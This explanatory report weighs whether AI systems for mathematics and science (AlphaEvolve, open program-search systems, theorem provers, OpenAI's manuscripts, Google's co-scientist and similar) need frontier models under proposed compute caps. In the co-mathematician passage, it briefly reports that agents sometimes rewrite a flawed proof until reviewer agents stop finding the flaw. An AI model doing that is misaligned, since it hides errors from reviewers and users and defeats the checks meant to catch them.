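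In May 2026, Google DeepMind reviewed a year of further uses of AlphaEvolve. It improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It raised the share of power-grid problems for which another model could find a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It also suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, used it to make its models of molecular forces about four times faster. All these figures come from Google or its customers. The review doesn't compare Gemini with a smaller model on any of these tasks, so it doesn't show how many of the gains needed a frontier model.

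### Google's comparisons of large and small models

Google DeepMind reports that FunSearch gained nothing from larger models. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. FunSearch requested only a few lines of code at a time and gave the model little information about the problem, so a more capable model had little opportunity to do better.

AlphaEvolve did gain from better models. When its developers reran the matrix problem with a single small model instead of the usual pair of Gemini models, the results were clearly worse. But they didn't name the small model, and they didn't repeat this comparison on the kissing number problem. If they used Gemini 2.0 Flash, even the small model probably took more than 1e24 FLOP to train. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well AlphaEvolve would work with a model trained below MIRI's limit.

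Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, ran a more informative comparison between an expensive model and one whose output cost about a thirtieth as much. They tested both on the first autocorrelation inequality, where the task is to design a curve that never drops below zero and that, when combined with a shifted mirror image of itself, gives as low a peak as possible for its area. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it cost about a fifteenth as much overall. The cheapest way to beat the published record was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total.

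The cheap model did worse on a harder problem, the search for small Nikodym sets, and never found the most elaborate constructions. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a kind of finite grid, chosen so that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the expensive model's advantage grows when a problem needs deeper mathematical insight. They also found that the expensive model alone sometimes did worse than a mixture of the two, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions added variety.

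### What open models have achieved

ThetaEvolve uses a single open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the reasoning of a much larger model. Wang and colleagues used it to improve the best known results on two problems. Their circle packing scores 2.63598, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586, and they lowered the autocorrelation record from 1.503164 to 1.503133.

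The team also tried training the model during the search by rewarding it for programs that scored well. This raised the average result on every problem where they tried it, although the model found a better packing than AlphaEvolve's even without this training.

The model still had to be above a minimum size to be useful. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at most 2.25 on circle packing after more than 300,000 programs, or 2.52 when the team trained it during a shorter search. The 8-billion-parameter model passed AlphaEvolve's score with about 33,000 programs. More attempts can make up for weaker suggestions only if some suggestions are good enough to build on.

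In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) tested a different open system on nine problems from AlphaEvolve's list. They ran it once with the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-30B and once with two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The table gives the best scores on five of the problems, next to Google's reported scores for AlphaEvolve.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve with Qwen3-Coder-30B | CodeEvolve with Gemini 2.5 |
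|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63597 |
| 32 circles in a square | higher | 2.93794 | 2.93956 | 2.93950 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | higher | 2.36583 | 2.36339 | 2.36583 |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon | lower | 3.93009 | 4.02786 | 3.93794 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50316 | 1.51343 | 1.55438 |

Of the nine problems, Qwen3-Coder beat AlphaEvolve on three, and Gemini 2.5 equalled or beat it on five. On the 26-circle problem, Qwen3-Coder passed AlphaEvolve's score after about 900 calls costing $6, while Gemini 2.5 needed about 400 calls costing $35. The paper's abstract describes the cost difference as roughly an order of magnitude, but the ratio is closer to six. As in Google's comparison, the smaller model needed about twice as many calls.

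CodeEvolve trails badly on autocorrelation, more likely because of its search method or budget than its base model. Assumpção and colleagues suggest that a stronger base model might help, but in their own results Gemini 2.5 did worse than Qwen3-Coder in the same software. ThetaEvolve's 8-billion-parameter model beat both, reaching 1.5068 from a weak starting program that Google had published. The hexagon problems are better evidence for large models, since Gemini 2.5 came close to AlphaEvolve there and Qwen3-Coder didn't.

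The software around the model can matter as much as the model. With Qwen3-Coder and equal budgets, CodeEvolve scored 2.636 on packing 26 circles, while two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, scored 2.625 and 2.616. ShinkaEvolve had earlier reached 2.63598 with a group of frontier models. The two ShinkaEvolve runs weren't otherwise matched, but a large model may be able to make up for a search method that doesn't suit a small one.

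### The compute behind the small models

Even a model with 8 billion parameters can exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. With Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives 6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.7e24 FLOP, which is 70% over the limit without counting the teacher model. A developer training a new model of the same size under the treaty would have to stop at about 21 trillion tokens.

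Qwen3-Coder-30B has more parameters but probably took less compute to train, because it is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3.3 billion of them for each token. If Alibaba trained it on the same 36 trillion tokens, the total is about 7e23 FLOP. The model would exceed MIRI's limit only if Alibaba used more than 50 trillion tokens.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is the clearest case of a model below the limit, with an estimated training compute of 2e23 to 4e23 FLOP. Assumpção and colleagues tested it on packing 32 circles. Its result was just short of AlphaEvolve's within the normal budget and better than AlphaEvolve's after 50 more rounds.

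| System and model | Training compute (FLOP) | 26 circles | 32 circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeEvolve, gpt-oss-20b | 2e23 to 4e23 | – | 2.93535, then 2.93957 with more rounds |
| CodeEvolve, Qwen3-Coder-30B | about 7e23 | 2.63598 | 2.93956 |
| ThetaEvolve, 8-billion model | about 1.7e24 | 2.63598 | – |
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | undisclosed, Pro probably above 1e25 | 2.63586 | 2.93794 |

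On this problem, gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with less than half the compute MIRI would allow, can match a system whose larger model probably took at least 25 times as much compute to train.

The proposed caps also leave plenty of room for the extra searching. MIRI's draft would count only the part where ThetaEvolve trains its model during the search. That training had 65 steps, each producing 512 replies of at most 16,384 tokens. Generating those tokens and training on them takes about eight operations per parameter per token, so the whole run used at most about 3.5e19 FLOP. MIRI would require permission only above 1e22 FLOP, nearly 300 times as much.

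### Why these problems favour small models

The developers of the open systems knew that a better answer existed and roughly how good it was, an advantage AlphaEvolve lacked. Such knowledge can help a great deal. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a grid of q² points, where q is a perfect square. At first it found sets that left out only about q log q points. Then they told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, which is far more when q is large, but didn't explain how. AlphaEvolve improved immediately and eventually matched that figure.

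One of ThetaEvolve's two records also depended directly on AlphaEvolve. For the autocorrelation problem, Wang and colleagues started the search from AlphaEvolve's published solution, and their model mostly made small adjustments to it. Without that solution, the same small model reached 1.5068, which beats the human record of 1.5098 and covers roughly half the distance from there to AlphaEvolve's result. It needed a larger model's earlier work to set a new record.

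Circle packing also no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones. On the 32-circle problem, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4-mini and gpt-oss-20b all reached 2.93957 in CodeEvolve, as did Qwen3-Coder in another set of runs. This packing may well be the best possible, or at least very hard to beat. With 26 circles, ThetaEvolve improved on AlphaEvolve by about 0.005%. A small model that matches a large one here might still do worse on a problem with more room for improvement.

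Neither ThetaEvolve nor CodeEvolve was tried on matrix multiplication, the one problem in Google's published test where using only a small model gave worse results. Nor was either tried on anything like Google's engineering work, where a model must understand a large existing program before it can improve it.

Newer work on less familiar problems gives large models a bigger role. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) looked for the largest number of ones that a table of zeros and ones can hold without any three rows and three columns crossing only in ones. For most of the table sizes they tried, nobody had published a good construction to start from. They were the first to find the exact answer for three sizes, and they set lower bounds for 41 more, at $15 to $30 each. TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve can adapt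 a model's weights to a single problem, but this team used OpenEvolve with several commercial models and did not change their weights.

Bhan and colleagues began the search with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7, then added Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, in later rounds. They found that the cheaper models could design a good basic program, but getting close to the theoretical maximum required the stronger one. They observed this while setting up the search, not in a controlled test, and late improvements are harder for any model. Still, the finding fits what happened with Nikodym sets. Even the cheaper models were commercial ones that probably took more than 1e24 FLOP to train, so the result provides little evidence about models below MIRI's limit.

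Smith gives another reason to doubt that clever software can replace a good model. He built an agent that follows the scientific method, with hypotheses, predictions and tests, and it wrote a program that beat a standard tool at finding patterns in DNA. In a preregistered test, he then removed parts of the agent to see which ones mattered. Seven of the ten versions did no better than asking the same model the same question repeatedly and keeping the best answer. The complete agent did worse than this repeated sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. Smith concludes that such agents mostly sample and recombine what the model learned in training.

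If he is right, a model below the cap can't use search to reach ideas that its training never made likely. But his agent worked mainly by reading its own notes, while AlphaEvolve and CodeEvolve select from a large population of programs. He thinks his results support that design. In CodeEvolve's own tests, repeatedly asking the model to improve the same starting program did worse than the full search. Selection therefore seems to help, though it needs a model that can produce useful variations.

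The cost of testing also limits how far extra attempts can replace a better model. Circle packings take seconds or minutes to test, so doubling the attempts costs very little. But testing one AlphaEvolve candidate can take 100 hours of computing. If a small model needed 2,000 such candidates where a large one needed 1,000, the extra testing would take 100,000 hours. Even at ten cents an hour, that is $10,000, while CodeEvolve's calls to Gemini 2.5 cost about nine cents each. The large model would be much cheaper overall. A cap would therefore make expensive simulations and engineering problems harder to work on, even if a small model could eventually solve them. When the test is a laboratory experiment, each wasted attempt may take weeks.

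Program search also suits only some mathematical problems. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve best at constructions that were already within reach but nobody had taken the time to find, and they don't recommend it for problems that need a new idea. An evaluator can check that a construction works for many numbers but can't prove that it works for all of them. When AlphaEvolve found a promising pattern for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, the team needed Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning system, to prove it and AlphaProof to check the proof formally.

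## Whether theorem proving needs a frontier model: AlphaProof and its successors

AlphaProof's network has just 3 billion parameters, and a small model should do well at proving theorems because Lean checks every step automatically. But since 2025, much larger general models have solved harder problems by reasoning in ordinary language.

### How AlphaProof finds a proof

People and programs build Lean proofs from commands called tactics. After each tactic, Lean displays the facts established so far and the goals that remain. To prove that some prime is larger than n, for example, one tactic can let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The remaining goal is to show that p is prime and larger than n, and another tactic can split this into two separate goals.

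AlphaProof's network reads Lean's display and produces a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps are left. A search program runs the tactics in Lean, drops the ones that fail, and spends most of its time on the branches that look closest to a proof. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess and Go in much the same way.

The network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 examples of tactics in Mathlib, a library of human-written mathematics in Lean. Finally, it trained by reinforcement learning on the 80 million translated practice problems. For each attempt, the software randomly assigned the network to prove or disprove the statement.

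Mistranslated problems are often false, but they were still useful for training because AlphaProof could practice by disproving them. Mistranslations were common. When Hubert and colleagues tested the translator, a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 50 Olympiad problems, its first attempt was right 60% of the time overall and 33% of the time in combinatorics.

For each of the hardest theorems, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof's network trains further on these while it keeps trying to prove the original. On 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes of search on one TPU and 44% with 12 hours. With 500 TPU-days per problem, including the training on variants, it solved 58%.

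### The 2024 Olympiad

Experts translated five of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, but neither of the combinatorics problems. One of the three it solved was the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. Together, the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

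Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems. If Google used 500 TPU-days on each problem, the largest amount in its benchmark tests, that would be about 200 chips running for two and a half days.

During the contest, Gemini 1.5 Pro also suggested 500 candidate answers for each problem that asked for an answer as well as a proof, as in "find all functions such that...". AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem but only 7% for the hardest one.

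### What AlphaProof needs from Gemini

The practice problems need translating only once, and anyone with a copy of the resulting dataset can train another prover on it without a large model. Each new problem needs its own variants and guessed answers, but an existing general model such as Gemini 1.5 Pro can produce both, and MIRI's draft would let people keep using it. Ordinary code also generates some of the variants, and a mathematician who wants a theorem proved usually has an answer in mind already.

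The dataset would be less useful for research because its problems rely on a fixed stock of school and undergraduate concepts. Research mathematicians keep defining new concepts, which somebody would also have to translate.

AlphaProof's own training would be the bigger problem under MIRI's limit on post-training. Hubert and colleagues measured its compute on Google's v6e chips, the fastest of the period, which puts the reinforcement learning at 2e24 to 3e24 FLOP, near the top of the earlier estimate.

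### Open provers

Several teams have published provers that anyone can download. Most write a whole proof at once, often after reasoning in ordinary language, and make many attempts at each problem. The table gives their scores on miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, and on PutnamBench, drawn from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. The compute column leaves out the open provers' specialised training and Gemini's share of AlphaProof.

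| Prover | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 72 billion | about 8e24 | 80.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | about 3e24 | 88.9% | 5.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, small | 8 billion | about 1.7e24 | 84.6% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, large | 32 billion | about 7e24 | 90.4% | about 13% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes | 3 billion | 2e24 to 3e24 | 96.3% | 27.9% |
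| AlphaProof, 500 TPU-days | 3 billion | 2e24 to 3e24 | 99.6% | 56.1% |

The Goedel-Prover-V2 scores come from the 2025 paper by Lin, Tang and colleagues, who used the full PutnamBench. The other scores come from Hubert and colleagues, who used a subset of 189 PutnamBench problems and a corrected version of miniF2F. The number of attempts also varied. These differences could account for a few percentage points, but hardly for the gap between 5% and 28%.

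Model size explains little of the difference in scores between these provers. The smallest network scores best, and the 8-billion-parameter Goedel prover comes within about four points of a DeepSeek model over 80 times its size. AlphaProof and the open provers each took a few times 1e24 FLOP in total. Most of the open provers' compute went into training the general base models they were built on, while Google used most of AlphaProof's for practice with Lean. For proving stated theorems, such practice seems to be a better use of compute than training a general base model. MIRI's draft places its strictest limits on that kind of practice, although a team could still train an existing model such as Qwen3 on proofs with up to 1e23 FLOP.

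### General models that argue in words

A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. A post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model worked without tools, internet access or Lean, and had about as much time as the students. OpenAI didn't say how much compute it used in that time.

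Attention then moved to FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished advanced problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author helped write some of them, reports that the best models solved 2% at the launch in late 2024. The organisers thought the problems would remain too hard for models for years, but within months the scores were between 10 and 25%. Epoch therefore brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley in May 2025 to write Tier 4, a set of problems that a professional might give to a collaborator.

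*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems (48%). Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 19% in Epoch's standard setup. The system uses the base model without further training. One agent divides a project among others, which search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Reviewer agents must approve each report. The system had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on tokens, so some of the gain came from extra inference compute. Zheng and colleagues didn't report a run on a smaller base model, which would have been the most useful comparison for judging the effect of compute caps.

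In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch had found errors in 42% of the 350 problems across all tiers, revised 135 and removed 12. The co-mathematician's score predates the correction, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

Another reason for caution about OpenAI's scores is that the company paid for FrontierMath and had access to nearly all of the original problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them (*Thinking Machines*, 2025). FrontierMath also marks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a right answer reached by a faulty argument.

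Research problems rarely have a known answer to check a proof against. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the co-mathematician an open question about finite groups from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of unsolved problems. It wrote a proof, and one of its own reviewer agents found a gap. Lackenby read the rejected draft, thought the strategy very clever, and saw how to fill the gap. The completed proof showed that the answer to the question is yes. Lackenby had chosen the problem and knew the field well, and he thinks the system works best for people who know the field they are using it in.

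The co-mathematician's proofs are all informal, and none are checked in Lean. Zheng and colleagues found that, in rare cases, an agent under pressure to satisfy its reviewers rewrites a flawed argument until they can no longer find the flaw. People also find such arguments hard to untangle.

### OpenAI's manuscripts and the checks so far

OpenAI's recent results combine informal reasoning with Lean. In August 2026 it announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten old problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model found the arguments using tokens worth roughly $2,000 at the prices of an existing model. People then wrote them up with the model's help, and the model translated them into Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no unproved steps. Lean can't check originality, though, and experts told Scientific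 American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, from a model it hasn't released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took only as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's top subscription service. If that figure is right, these results depend mainly on how good the model is, and a weaker model might not find them even with much more time.

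The number of correct results is still uncertain. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and the construction behind two others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that OpenAI also revised 14 more. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be right or fixable, but also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among the proofs Lean hasn't checked.

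A valid Lean proof may not prove what the paper it accompanies claims. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found different arguments in the Lean proof and the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

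The dispute over Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is more serious. In October OpenAI claimed a proof that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense, which is half of another prize problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code along with the committee's assessment. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit points out that the prize's official description excludes this weak kind of existence unless the solver also proves further properties, which he says OpenAI has not done. Even when Lean confirms a proof, experts still have to judge whether it proves the intended theorem.

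### What a cap would leave

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) divides research into discovering patterns, proving theorems and constructing counterexamples. Under a compute cap, AI could still do much of the proving and some of the counterexample construction, as long as somebody has already stated the problem in Lean. All the provers in the table are at less than a hundredth of Aguirre's limit. Under MIRI's limit, existing provers would stay available and modest improvements would be legal.

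Systems that produce long informal arguments currently rely on frontier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model were all very likely trained with far more than 1e24 FLOP, the lower cap, but their developers haven't disclosed enough to tell whether they exceed 1e27. No one has shown a model below the lower cap doing comparable work. A small model may still be capable of it, but the burden of proof is on those who expect it to be.

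Less is known about choosing problems. Mathematicians chose them for the co-mathematician. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in OpenAI's October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model itself had probably proposed them. OpenAI didn't comment. If a cap took away the ability to choose problems, mathematicians could go back to choosing them, so the loss would be smaller than losing the proofs.

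The case for expecting less loss is that formal provers are catching up. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists their recent results. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, and two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. AxiomProver has also settled Fel's conjecture, an open question in algebra. Math, Inc.'s Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the Fields Medal-winning proofs about sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions.

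It isn't clear that any of these results came from a small model. Numina-Lean-Agent is open-source software, but it got its perfect score with Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time. The training compute behind AxiomProver and Seed-Prover 1.5 isn't public.

Formal systems also often start from an argument found by a person or another system. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes software that wrote Lean proofs for seven theorems from two papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős, after the commercial prover Aristotle had failed on both papers. An agent built on Gemini Deep Think had already informally solved the main case in one of those papers.

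Length is also an obstacle. A major theorem can take tens of thousands of lines of Lean, and *FormaTheoria* (2026) reports that an agent typically can't finish a proof that long reliably in one run. Its software breaks the theorem into smaller lemmas and proves them one at a time. A small prover might manage many of the lemmas with a good plan. For the 8-dimensional sphere packing proof, Gauss used a plan that people had prepared. Under a low cap, mathematicians would probably have to write more of these plans themselves, or get them from a large model that the law still allowed them to use.

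## How the AI co-scientist works and what its experiments showed

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks a theorem prover's work in seconds. Testing whether a drug slows a leukaemia takes weeks and costs money, so a system that suggests drugs must choose its best ideas before anyone knows which are right. In Google's AI co-scientist, the general language model both produces the ideas and does most of the choosing, so a weaker base model could make both the ideas and the choices worse.

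### From a research goal to a ranked list

The design comes from the system's preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025). The agents are copies of one Gemini model with different instructions. Ordinary software passes text between them, stores the results and decides which agent runs next. Suppose a researcher asks which proteins a drug could target to stop the liver from scarring. The work goes roughly like this:

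1. The model turns the request into a plan, with criteria such as novelty and whether a laboratory could test the idea. A supervisor agent queues the tasks and shares out the computing.
2. The generation agent searches the web for papers and writes hypotheses. Sometimes the model also writes out a debate between imaginary experts and takes a hypothesis from the result.
3. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick review removes ideas that are plainly wrong or already known. Slower reviews search the literature, split the idea into its assumptions and check them one at a time.
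4. The proximity agent works out which hypotheses resemble each other, so that similar ones can compete directly.
5. The ranking agent compares two hypotheses and picks the better one. Software then adjusts the ratings of both.
6. The evolution agent takes highly rated hypotheses and simplifies them, repairs them or combines them. The results enter the tournament as new hypotheses, and the originals stay in.
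7. The meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up. Software adds its summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round. At the end, the agent writes an overview for the researcher.

The AI co-scientist improves its ideas within a run without changing the model's weights, so this work wouldn't count as training under MIRI's draft treaty.

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, the software first calculates A's expected score from the two ratings:

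expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

It then adds K × (result − expected score) to A's rating, where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far a single match can move a rating. New hypotheses start at 1200. Against a hypothesis rated 1400, a new one has an expected score of 0.24, so with K at 32 (a common value in chess) it gains 24 points if it wins. It would gain 16 for beating another new hypothesis.

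The system uses these ratings to allocate compute. The ranking agent compares the leading hypotheses through a long simulated debate and the others through a single quick comparison. The evolution agent also concentrates on the leaders. A hypothesis that loses its first few matches may therefore get little further attention, even if it is true.

Gottweis and colleagues found that, across 203 research goals, the best ratings kept rising as runs went on. But this only means that Gemini rated the newer ideas above the older ones. To check whether higher-rated answers are more often correct, the team tested the system on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. They were, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. That is reassuring, but picking the right answer to an exam question is easier than judging an untested idea.

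Experts were less decisive when they ranked the co-scientist's output on 11 research goals, from best to worst, against the output of three general models working alone. The co-scientist came first overall with an average rank of 2.36, but ranking at random would give 2.5, so the experts apparently saw only a small difference between the full system and a good general model with a prompt.

### Drugs for leukaemia

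Acute myeloid leukaemia is a fast-growing blood cancer. The team asked the co-scientist to suggest existing drugs that might treat it. This strategy, called repurposing, saves years of safety testing when it works. The system scored a long list of approved drugs, and cancer specialists chose five of its suggestions to test in the laboratory.

The test measured how well leukaemia cells survived at different doses of each drug. Three of the five drugs reduced survival. Binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma, halved the survival of one cell line at a concentration of only 7 nanomolar. This was largely expected because binimetinib blocks a growth signal that many leukaemias rely on, and doctors had already tried it in a small trial of leukaemia patients.

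Gottweis and colleagues answered the objection about known drugs by testing three further candidates for which they had found no earlier laboratory evidence in this leukaemia. One of them, KIRA6, halved survival in the KG-1 cell line at 13 nanomolar. Halving survival in two other leukaemia cell lines took roughly 40 and 60 times that concentration. KIRA6 is an unapproved research compound, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing attractive.

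Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, so three successes out of five is impressive only if drugs chosen another way would have done worse. The result also partly reflects the judgment of the specialists, who made the final selection. A fall in cell survival doesn't confirm the mechanism the system proposed, because a drug can harm a cell by several routes.

The journal version, published in *Nature* in May 2026, also covers combinations of drugs that worked better together than separately. According to Nature Asia, the researchers accept that only rigorous preclinical and clinical testing can establish whether the treatments work. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how strongly scientists may word claims about AI results, takes a similar position. It argues that the evidence supports saying that the system, guided by experts, generated candidates that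 then did well in cells, but falls far short of showing that it found a treatment for leukaemia.

### Targets for liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz's group at Stanford asked the co-scientist how changes to chromatin, the packaging of DNA inside cells, might contribute to liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. The system proposed three kinds of protein that alter chromatin. The researchers tested drugs against these proteins in organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. Drugs aimed at two of the three kinds reduced the signs of fibrosis without poisoning the cells.

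One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, which is already approved to treat cancer. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the drug cut the chromatin changes caused by TGFβ, a protein that promotes scarring, by 91%. Vorinostat works by blocking enzymes that modify chromatin, so the experiment measured something close to the drug's direct effect. It did not show whether vorinostat would reduce scarring in a patient who has had liver disease for ten years.

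The novelty is also in dispute. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist in 2025 that researchers already knew the drugs were antifibrotic. If so, the system may have mostly retrieved a good idea from the literature rather than invented one. Retrieval can still help a laboratory that would have overlooked the idea, but it is weaker evidence that the work needed a frontier model.

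### How genes cross between bacterial species

The third experiment tested whether the co-scientist could reach an answer that scientists had found but not yet published. It concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a particular kind of bacterium and injects the DNA.

Phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs, are stretches of DNA that sit in a bacterium's chromosome and spread by exploiting phages. They can carry genes that make bacteria more dangerous. Most need both a phage's capsid and its tail, but a group called cf-PICIs make their own capsids. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London wanted to know how identical cf-PICIs had got into very different species, when most phages can infect only a narrow range of bacteria. Their experiments showed that the capsids can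 attach to tails from various phages, and each kind of tail lets the cf-PICI enter different bacteria.

The co-scientist put this explanation at the top of its list after two days. Gottweis and colleagues describe the input as "only minimal background information". Horizons' *Large language models* specifies that the system received Costa's research question, his introduction and his list of references. An introduction written by someone who already knows the answer can reveal a lot about it without stating it, and a reference list shows which earlier work is relevant.

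Part of the answer had also been published already. *Phage-inducible chromosomal islands are ubiquitous within the bacterial universe* (Fillol-Salom, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues, 2018) reported PICIs across a wide range of bacteria and showed that they travel in phage-like particles. A 2022 review, *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for the human gut microbiome*, explains how ordinary PICIs hijack the capsids of an active phage. In 2023, Penadés's group reported that cf-PICIs take their tails from phages, and New Scientist found that the co-scientist had been able to use that paper. The remaining step was to recognise that the tails could come from the phages of other species.

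Penadés replied, also in New Scientist, that the pieces had all been published separately and the system put them together. That seems fair. The final result was secret because of a pending patent, so the system can't have looked it up, and plenty of good science combines known facts. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she wasn't surprised an AI could do this, but she called the study "more of a showcase paper". The study tested one question, chosen by people who knew the answer, so it can't show how often the system would succeed on others.

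The reference list may be the most important detail for judging compute caps. Small medical models came much closer to large ones when they were given the right document. A smaller model given Costa's introduction and references might have produced the same answer, and testing this would cost little.

### The 2026 release

Google DeepMind (2026) opened the co-scientist to individual researchers in May through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. No independent replication of the leukaemia or liver results is known. Wider access should at least produce a more typical sample of successes and failures than the three collaborations the developers picked.

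Google released a second tool at the same time, based partly on Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA. It writes programs for scientific data and scores them automatically, much as AlphaEvolve does. Tech Times reports that ERA produced 14 models for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions that beat the official ensemble of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Software can check a forecast against past admissions in minutes, so ERA can make many bad suggestions and still be useful, unlike the co-scientist.

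### Robin, Kosmos and the Virtual Lab

Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, uses agents to search the literature, propose an experiment, analyse the data that people collect in the laboratory, and suggest what to try next. According to Nature Asia, Robin's base models are OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

FutureHouse used Robin on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris, and then listed drugs that might do this. After a first round of tests, it proposed ripasudil, a drug approved in Japan for glaucoma, which helped cultured cells clear more debris. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to a protein that pumps fats out of cells as a possible new target. As with the co-scientist, Nature Asia notes that such treatments still need preclinical tests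 and clinical trials.

The choice of o4-mini is mildly encouraging for people who hope to do without the largest models, since OpenAI sold it as a small, cheap model. But OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute, and a model that is cheap to run may have been trained using a much larger one.

Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific, works for up to 12 hours on a dataset and a research goal, alternating between analyzing data and reading the literature. Its developers asked experts to check 102 statements from its reports, and the experts judged 79.4% of them accurate. They found about 86% of the statements based on data analysis accurate, and 82% of those based on the literature, but only 58% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation. Interpretation is the part of the work closest to forming a hypothesis, and a scientist would have to treat Kosmos's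 interpretations as only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

In Stanford's Virtual Lab, agents built on GPT-4o, with roles such as immunologist and computational biologist, held written meetings to plan how to redesign nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind to newer variants of the COVID-19 virus. For the design work, the agents chose specialised tools: the protein language model ESM, a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together, and the older modelling program Rosetta. The researchers made 92 of the designs in the laboratory. Over 90% were soluble and easy to produce, and two bound to recent variants better than the original nanobodies did.

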